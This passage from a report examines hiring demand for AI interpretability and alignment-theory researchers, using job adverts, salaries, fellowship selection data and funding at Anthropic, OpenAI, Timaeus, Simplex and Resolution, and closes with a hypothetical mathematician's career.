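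The figure of 657 is uncertain. The group admits that the border between safety and neighbouring subjects, including the broader field of explainable AI, is fuzzy, and a language model decided which side work fell on from abstracts alone. Papers also lag behind changes in employment, since a researcher who lost a post in January could easily have a paper accepted in September.

### Vacancies in 2025 and 2026

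Adverts are a more direct sign of hiring demand, since they show an employer trying to fill a post. They also show that interpretability is a small part of the AI companies' hiring. *Three AI Labs, 708 Open Roles, And a Glimpse of the Future*, a newsletter post that seems to date from the turn of 2026, sorted the open roles at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the help of an AI agent. Three of the roles, all at Anthropic, were dedicated to interpretability. There may have been more interpretability jobs than that, since a general research advert can also lead to one.

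In a March 2026 study for the research institute Epoch AI, *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, Denain and Hutcheson found that research made up 12% of open roles at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI. Sales and related work made up 31% at Anthropic, up from 17% a year earlier, and 28% at OpenAI.

A small research share can still mean many research jobs, and the number of jobs can rise as the share falls. If a company grew from 500 open roles, 100 of them in research, to 1,000 with 120 in research, the research share would drop from 20% to 12% while research vacancies rose by a fifth. The shares show that interpretability is becoming a smaller part of these companies, which may matter when a team argues for its budget, but they don't show that interpretability teams are hiring less.

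The two studies also give different counts of research adverts at OpenAI. The newsletter found only seven. Denain and Hutcheson report that OpenAI's 21 chip-design roles were 3% of its listings, which implies about 700 listings, and the 7% that were for research would be about 50. The two studies probably defined research differently, since OpenAI is unlikely to have increased its research hiring sevenfold in a couple of months.

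The clearest dated evidence for interpretability is Anthropic's *[Expression of Interest] Research Manager, Interpretability* (2026), which a job board dates to 1 April 2026. Anthropic says there that the team has no open manager posts but is "actively growing" its research engineers and research scientists. It had also advertised for an interpretability research scientist in January. The notice lists a salary of $340,000 to $425,000 for the manager role, so a count of adverts would include a post that wasn't open. It is still evidence of demand for engineers and scientists, although Anthropic doesn't say how many it wants.

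The longest record of job adverts comes from the job board of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* (2026) covers AI safety and security roles from March 2023 to March 2026. The big AI companies posted 645 of them, including 253 from Anthropic. The UK AI Security Institute posted 215, so Anthropic and the Institute together account for about one advert in eight. The board labels roles by skill, not research subject, so its labels don't show how many were in interpretability.

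The board added about 100 roles a month over the three years. Conor mentions more than 300 open at once in *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For*, a newsletter from the same organisation, so a typical advert stays up for about three months. If Anthropic's three interpretability adverts turned over at that rate, the company would post about a dozen a year. This is a very rough figure, since large companies often leave the same research advert up for much longer and hire from it repeatedly.

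Few vacancies are aimed at beginners. *AIS Hiring Snapshot* (2026) collected the 69 roles that eight AI safety organisations had open on 17 June 2026, using data from their hiring systems. Only 6%, about four roles, were clearly open to people early in their careers, while 46% had an explicitly senior title and many of the rest did not indicate a level. Anthropic's listings had a similar share of early-career roles. Not all eight organisations were interpretability employers, and some organisations also hire through their networks without advertising. Still, four roles is very few compared with the roughly 120 fellows that MATS alone took on that summer.

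### How one purchase would change the count

So few employers provide the posts that one company's decision can change the total by a quarter. For example, IT之家 reported in November 2026 that OpenAI had discussed buying Goodfire, which had 29 people in the census and has probably grown since. McAleese counts all of OpenAI's staff under language model safety, so if the purchase had gone ahead, an updated census would no longer count those 29 under interpretability.

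| What happens | Actual interpretability posts | Census total |
|---|---|---|
| Goodfire stays independent | 122 | 122 |
| OpenAI buys it and keeps all 29 on interpretability | 122 | 93 |
| OpenAI buys it and moves 10 to commercial products | 112 | 93 |
| Goodfire closes and its staff leave the field | 93 | 93 |

The census would show a 24% fall in each of the three lower rows. Anthropic's share of the total would rise from 33% to 43% even though it had hired no one. To tell the cases apart, someone would have to find out what the 29 people were doing a year later. That would take longer than reading a team page, particularly since OpenAI might not list them as a separate team.

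The opposite error may already have occurred. McAleese counts Apollo Research under evaluations, so if Apollo's interpretability staff did move to Goodfire in 2025, the interpretability total rose even though no one created a post.

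## How much of the demand is for theorists

The census sorts people by employer, so it can't show how many are theorists. Job adverts and fellowship records suggest that employers like to hire people trained in mathematics or physics, but that very few pay them mainly to do theory.

### Mathematical training in experimental jobs

Anthropic, the largest employer in the census, gives little weight to which subject its researchers studied. In January 2026 it advertised for a research scientist with a strong research record in any field, some work on interpretability, and a bachelor's degree in a related field or equivalent experience. The salary was $315,000 to $560,000, plus shares. In 2023 most of the interpretability team had come from other careers, including physics, mathematics, biology and neuroscience. But everyone on the team has to program, so a mathematician there would do theory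 only as part of an experimental job.

Research engineers get the same salary range as research scientists. Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Interpretability* lists five to ten or more years of experience building software and no mathematical qualification. Someone with a new doctorate in geometry could therefore compete only for the scientist posts, and would first need some experience in interpretability research.

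The best evidence that mathematical skill helps comes from the MATS fellowship. MATS's *Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles* uses data from summer 2026 to estimate how each of an applicant's scores affected the odds that at least one stream would rank them. The odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The table gives the estimates as multipliers. A multiplier of 2 means that an applicant one standard deviation above average on a score, or roughly in the top sixth, had twice the odds of an applicant who was average on that score and had the same other scores.

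| Score | Interpretability streams | Dangerous-capability streams | Control and oversight streams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 3.2 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| Research skill, adjusted for relevance | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Machine learning engineering | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Software engineering | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| Soft skills | 1.2 | 0.7 | 1.6 |

If an average applicant had a 5% chance with the interpretability streams, one with a high mathematics score would have had about 14%. With the control and oversight streams, the same score would have raised a 5% chance to only about 6%.

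These multipliers are rough. Only 325 of the 604 interpretability applicants had complete scores, and the streams ranked at most 41 of them. MATS also left out Neel Nanda's stream, which practises pragmatic interpretability and might have valued mathematics less. The written summary doesn't always match the figures. According to the summary, control streams weighed mathematics strongly against applicants, but the regression shows a slight preference for it. In its project overview, MATS warns against making too much of findings from a single cohort.

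The low figure for software engineering doesn't mean that the streams would take people who can't program, because most of the applicants they saw had already passed a central screening that gave 28% of the marks to machine learning and software engineering and only 7% to mathematics. Mathematicians who couldn't program had probably been screened out. So interpretability mentors seem to prefer the better mathematicians among people who can program. Many of these mentors work for organisations that hire, so the preference probably carries over to jobs.

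### Timaeus and Simplex

Two groups in the census, Timaeus and Simplex, started from a mathematical theory and then looked for uses in interpretability. Timaeus works on singular learning theory, the branch of statistics that Lucius Bushnaq relied on in his 2023 debate. One of its central ideas is to count how many of a network's weights effectively matter. Imagine two networks that each have two weights, a and b, which can take any value between −1 and 1. The first network's error is a² + b², so both weights matter. The second network's error is a², so b makes no difference. In the first network, the weight settings with an error below 0.01 fill a disc with an area of about 0.03. In the second they fill a strip with an area of 0.4. If the limit falls to 0.0001, the disc shrinks 100-fold but the strip only tenfold. The theory reads the effective number of weights from this rate, which gives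 two for the first network and one for the second. (Its own measure, the learning coefficient, is half this number.)

Nobody can measure such areas for a network with billions of weights. Timaeus estimates them by sampling, taking many small random steps away from the trained weights and recording how the error changes. When Timaeus started in October 2023, it wasn't sure that this would work at scale, or that the theory's predictions held for realistic models. Murfet, its director of research, reported that the group had extended its main techniques to models with billions of parameters in 2024. With its current method, spectroscopy, the group looks for structure in a network by measuring how strongly the network's parts respond to slight changes in the data. A companion method, patterning, works backwards from the structure researchers want to the training data that should produce it.

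Timaeus had about 20 people in spring 2026, mainly in Berkeley, Melbourne and London (Timaeus, 2026). The census counted eight full-time equivalents there in September 2025, though some of the 20 may work part-time. Its funders include the UK AI Security Institute and Coefficient Giving, a foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy. The foundation recommended two grants to Timaeus in January 2025, totaling $1,557,000, according to Longterm Wiki's *Timaeus — Operating Expenses*.

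Even Timaeus mostly hires people who program. That spring it wanted three research scientists and described three kinds: an experimentalist, a statistician to improve the sampling, and a theorist. The theorist needed a graduate degree, preferably a doctorate, and the ability to prove theorems. Programming was only a plus, and the coding assessment was optional. If Timaeus hired one of each, it had one post for a mathematician who doesn't code. Timaeus' *Research Scientist* advert from that January described a job that was mainly running experiments and writing them up.

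Simplex uses computational mechanics, which *Adam Shai and Paul Riechers on Computational Mechanics* (Filan, 2024) describes as a part of physics that studies how to predict random processes. Suppose someone secretly picks one of two coins. One lands heads 75% of the time and the other 25%. An observer who starts out thinking both are equally likely should put the chance of the first coin at 75% after one head and 90% after two. After a head and a tail, in either order, the chance goes back to 50%. To predict the next flip, the observer needs to remember only this percentage. With three possible coins, the observer has three percentages that add up to 100, which a researcher can plot as a point in a triangle. For some processes, the points for all possible sequences form a fractal. In an interview published by Astera, Simplex's founders say they found that AI models organise information in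 consistent shapes of this kind, which they call belief-state geometries. Researchers with a theory of the data can calculate a shape in advance and check whether the model contains it, whereas with sparse autoencoders they usually train a dictionary first and then ask what each feature means.

Simplex once described its progress as limited by "just being two people", and the census counted two full-time equivalents there. At one stage Shai, one of the founders, had been promised $30,000 in early grants. The group's main backer is now the Astera Institute, a research organisation that puts its endowment at more than $3 billion in Simplex's job advert, *Senior Research Scientist*. In the advert, Simplex describes itself as a small team and asks for people who can do rigorous mathematics and also "get their hands dirty with real models and data". Like Timaeus, it wants what MATS's *Talent Needs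 of Technical AI Safety Teams* calls connectors, strong conceptual thinkers who link experiments and theory.

### Resolution and the new money for theory

The market for theorists changed in June 2026, when leaders of Timaeus and members of the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team announced a nonprofit called Resolution. They planned to have 40 to 80 full-time equivalents within two years and said that no large theory organisation existed in AI alignment. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* reports that the grant was confirmed six weeks after the first conversation. The grant is about 100 times the total that the foundation recommended for Timaeus in January 2025.

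Only some of this is demand for interpretability. Geoffrey Irving, Resolution's chief scientist, told 80,000 Hours that its first areas would be learning theory, scalable oversight (ways to supervise models more capable than their supervisors), complexity theory, personas, agent foundations and philosophy. If 60 people were spread evenly over the six areas, ten would work on learning theory, the area closest to interpretability. Timaeus and Simplex together had ten people in the census. Some of Resolution's ten would come from Timaeus, so fewer than ten of the posts would be new.

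The table compares what employers have asked for in research posts.

| Post | Research background | Programming | Salary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, research scientist | Strong record in any field, some interpretability | Python required | $315,000–560,000 |
| Timaeus, research scientist (theorist) | Graduate degree in mathematics, mathematical physics or theoretical computer science | A plus | $80,000–200,000 |
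| Simplex, research scientist | Preferably a doctorate in a subject such as physics or mathematics | Extensive machine learning experience preferred | $140,000–200,000 |
| Resolution, research scientist (philosophy) | Doctorate in a relevant field or a record of rigorous research | Ability to run experiments a plus | $236,000–930,000 |

Most capable researchers would join Resolution at one of its two lowest levels, which pay $236,000 and $346,000. Resolution's *Research Engineer* gives the same pay scale for engineers who work in its Berkeley office. The philosophy post shows what Resolution will pay for work that may be mainly conceptual, although it isn't an interpretability job. Until 2026, theorists at nonprofits usually earned much less than the AI companies paid.

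Few of these posts are for beginners. Resolution doesn't plan to recruit people who still need substantial mentorship, and its founders admit that this may reduce opportunities for them. Gillen, in *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, says that his team of five will hire other experienced researchers first, with interns and junior staff later. (Agent foundations tries to build mathematical theories of minds that reason and act.)

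For people earlier in their careers, fellowships are the main way in. Theory is one of seven tracks at MATS, and Jesse Hoogland, the executive director of Timaeus, is a former MATS fellow. MATS announced 120 places for summer 2026 without dividing them by track. One stream was at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small group in Berkeley that wants a systematic theory of how neural networks produce their behaviour. The stream asked for a strong background in mathematics. Another, with Abram Demski, who is now on Gillen's team, was in agent foundations. Demski's stream judged applicants roughly by multiplying their philosophical skill by their mathematical skill, so someone with 5 out of 10 in both might be chosen over someone with 9 in mathematics and 2 in philosophy. Simplex's founders also have a stream, which MATS lists under interpretability.

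Public funding for theory has also grown, mostly through grants to researchers who already have an employer. UK AISI's *Announcing the Alignment Project* (2025) announced a fund of over £15 million for alignment research, which Resolution's founders later put at £30 million. UK AISI's *Learning Theory* describes one of the fund's research areas, how training determines what a model does in new situations. The British research agency ARIA funds work on mathematical safety guarantees under its *Safeguarded AI V1.2* (2024), though this is not interpretability. In the United States, MIT News' *NSF renews support for MIT-led AI and physics institute* reports new federal funding for an institute that uses physics to understand AI. A physicist outside a university could also consider Principles of Intelligence's *Research Scientist* post, which pays $100,000 to $250,000 to develop physics-based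 models of data for testing interpretability tools.

### Whether the demand could disappear

The argument that theorists' jobs are insecure rests on four claims: few employers pay for theory, most of those that do rely on grants, large companies prefer results they can measure, and AI systems can now prove theorems. Theorists have replied to each, some more convincingly than others.

Timaeus and Simplex had 8% of the interpretability posts in the census, and some of their staff are engineers or experimenters. Timaeus's leaders have since helped found Resolution, so a theorist who doesn't get on with one group may find the same people at the other. But theorists can argue that their training doesn't depend on any one method. When Google DeepMind stopped prioritising sparse autoencoders in 2025, Timaeus had no reason to change direction, because it studies weights, while sparse autoencoders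 reconstruct activations. People who know probability or geometry can also apply to university departments that have no interest in interpretability.

I don't think this protects a specialist as well as it protects a generalist.

Someone who has spent five years on singular learning theory depends on it much as an autoencoder specialist depended on autoencoders, and in 2023 Timaeus itself wasn't sure the theory would work on large models. A theorist of superposition would be in a similar position if Nick Cammarata turns out to be right that most neurons have one main job.

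Dependence on grants is a more serious problem, because Coefficient Giving supports both Timaeus and Resolution. It is Resolution's only initial funder, and $52 million of the $160 million depends on successful hiring and on computing needs. The usual reply is that theory is cheap, since a theorist needs no large training runs. At $150,000 a year per person, the $1,557,000 that the foundation recommended for Timaeus would pay for about ten years of one researcher's work. A small foundation or a university could keep such a group going if a large donor left.

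Resolution has largely given up that advantage. It plans to spend heavily on AI systems that help with research, and it pays far more than Timaeus did. If 60 people cost $600,000 each a year, including computing (an illustrative figure), the $108 million base would last three years. Its founders hope to raise larger sums from several sources once they have results. An endowment like Astera's lasts longer, but it supports a research group only while the group fits the funder's plans. In February 2026, McCaleb and Chou announced in *Sharpening Astera's focus* that the institute was concentrating on two areas after five years of trying many.

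The companies' adverts show that they prefer measurable results. OpenAI's *Researcher, Alignment* advert describes a team that focuses on risks it can quantify, and OpenAI's *Researcher, Alignment Science* advert describes a team that puts promising techniques into the models OpenAI releases. Irving says the AI companies do hardly any theory, partly because experiments have worked so well for them.

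Theorists reply that experiments can't provide some of the assurance that companies will need. Suppose a company tests a model on 1,000 risky requests and sees no failures. The true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%, at 95% confidence, which would mean 3,000 failures a day if the model received a million such requests daily. More tests would lower that figure, but only for requests that resemble the ones tested. Irving is concerned about models more capable than the people who supervise them, which nobody can test yet. He compares them to a Go program that trains only against a weak opponent, learns moves that beat it, and then loses badly to a strong one. A theorem covers every case that meets its assumptions, including cases that don't exist yet.

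Real networks may not meet the assumptions, however. Resolution's founders want to prove that a training method becomes safe enough with sufficient time and data if the training process behaves in certain ways, and then to bring practice as close to those conditions as possible. They say they are not trying to prove guarantees for neural networks. Irving's own example of a serious obstacle came from an experiment on human debates about physics problems, in which dishonest debaters won with arguments so complicated that their honest opponents couldn't find the mistake. Theorists modeled the problem afterwards. This suggests that a company could reasonably pay for theory alongside experiments, but would be unwise to pay for theory alone.

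Demand for theorists may also fall if employers expect superintelligence soon. Gillen thinks agent foundations work, like most AI safety work, is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence arrives soon. An executive who expects it within three years might agree and hire more experimenters.

The newest worry is that AI systems can do the mathematics themselves. Resolution's founders cite the recent disproof of a Paul Erdős conjecture about distances between points as a dramatic example of what the best models can do. Irving expects theory to be easier to automate than experiments, because a computer can check a proof and a model can learn from the result. Automation would help a group produce more theory, but it could reduce the number of theorists the group employs.

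The best reply is that proving a theorem is only part of the job. The founders of Resolution suggest that the hardest part of mathematics may be choosing good definitions, and interpretability still has no agreed definition of a feature. An AI model could prove a hundred theorems that assume each feature is a direction in the activations. If real networks don't store features that way, the proofs would be correct but useless. *Can we safely automate alignment research?* similarly argues that conceptual research is harder to evaluate than experiments, because people have little besides their own reasoning to judge it by.

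Timaeus's experience supports this. It already uses AI assistants for calculations, code and experiments, and says its main bottleneck is now checking their work. It compares this to supervising graduate students and favours applicants with that experience. Senior mathematicians may so become more valuable as models improve. Beginners have a harder time, because many mathematicians learn which questions are worth asking by proving small results that others have stated.

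### One mathematician, with and without code

The hypothetical case of Ines, a mathematician, illustrates how much difference programming makes. She has a doctorate in probability, and in January 2024 a company hires her to work out when a sparse autoencoder recovers a network's true features. By the end of the year she has proved that it does when the features are rare enough and their vectors point in sufficiently different directions. In March 2025 the company decides that linear probes are good enough and stops its autoencoder research.

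Suppose first that Ines can program. She fits her first probe within days, since it needs less mathematics than her theorem did. The probe does well on the company's data, but she suspects it has learned a shortcut, such as treating every question as harmless. She writes a set of harmful questions, finds the probe misses most of them, and works out which training examples would correct it. By the summer she has joined the team that monitors the company's chatbot, on the same salary. She still does an occasional page of derivation, but her theorem stays unpublished and nobody pays her to extend it.

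Now suppose that she can't program. The colleague who had been turning her results into experiments now builds probes. Ines can explain why a probe might fail but can't show that it does, so her manager has little for her to do, and she starts looking for another job. Anthropic requires Python, and Simplex prefers people with extensive machine learning experience. A theorist's job at a group like Timaeus would suit her, but there may be only one, and she would have to learn a new theory and accept a salary of at most $200,000. A university might take her on a fixed-term contract. If the company had changed its mind in late 2026 instead, she could also have applied to Resolution, which would want evidence that she could run a project without much supervision.

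AI agents have improved her position somewhat, because by 2026 she could ask one to write the code for her test of the probe. She would still have to notice if the code measured the wrong thing, for example because the same questions were in both the training and test data. That requires reading code and designing a fair comparison, which is much less than Anthropic expects of its engineers. She could probably learn to do both in a few months, perhaps less time than she would need to find another post in theory.
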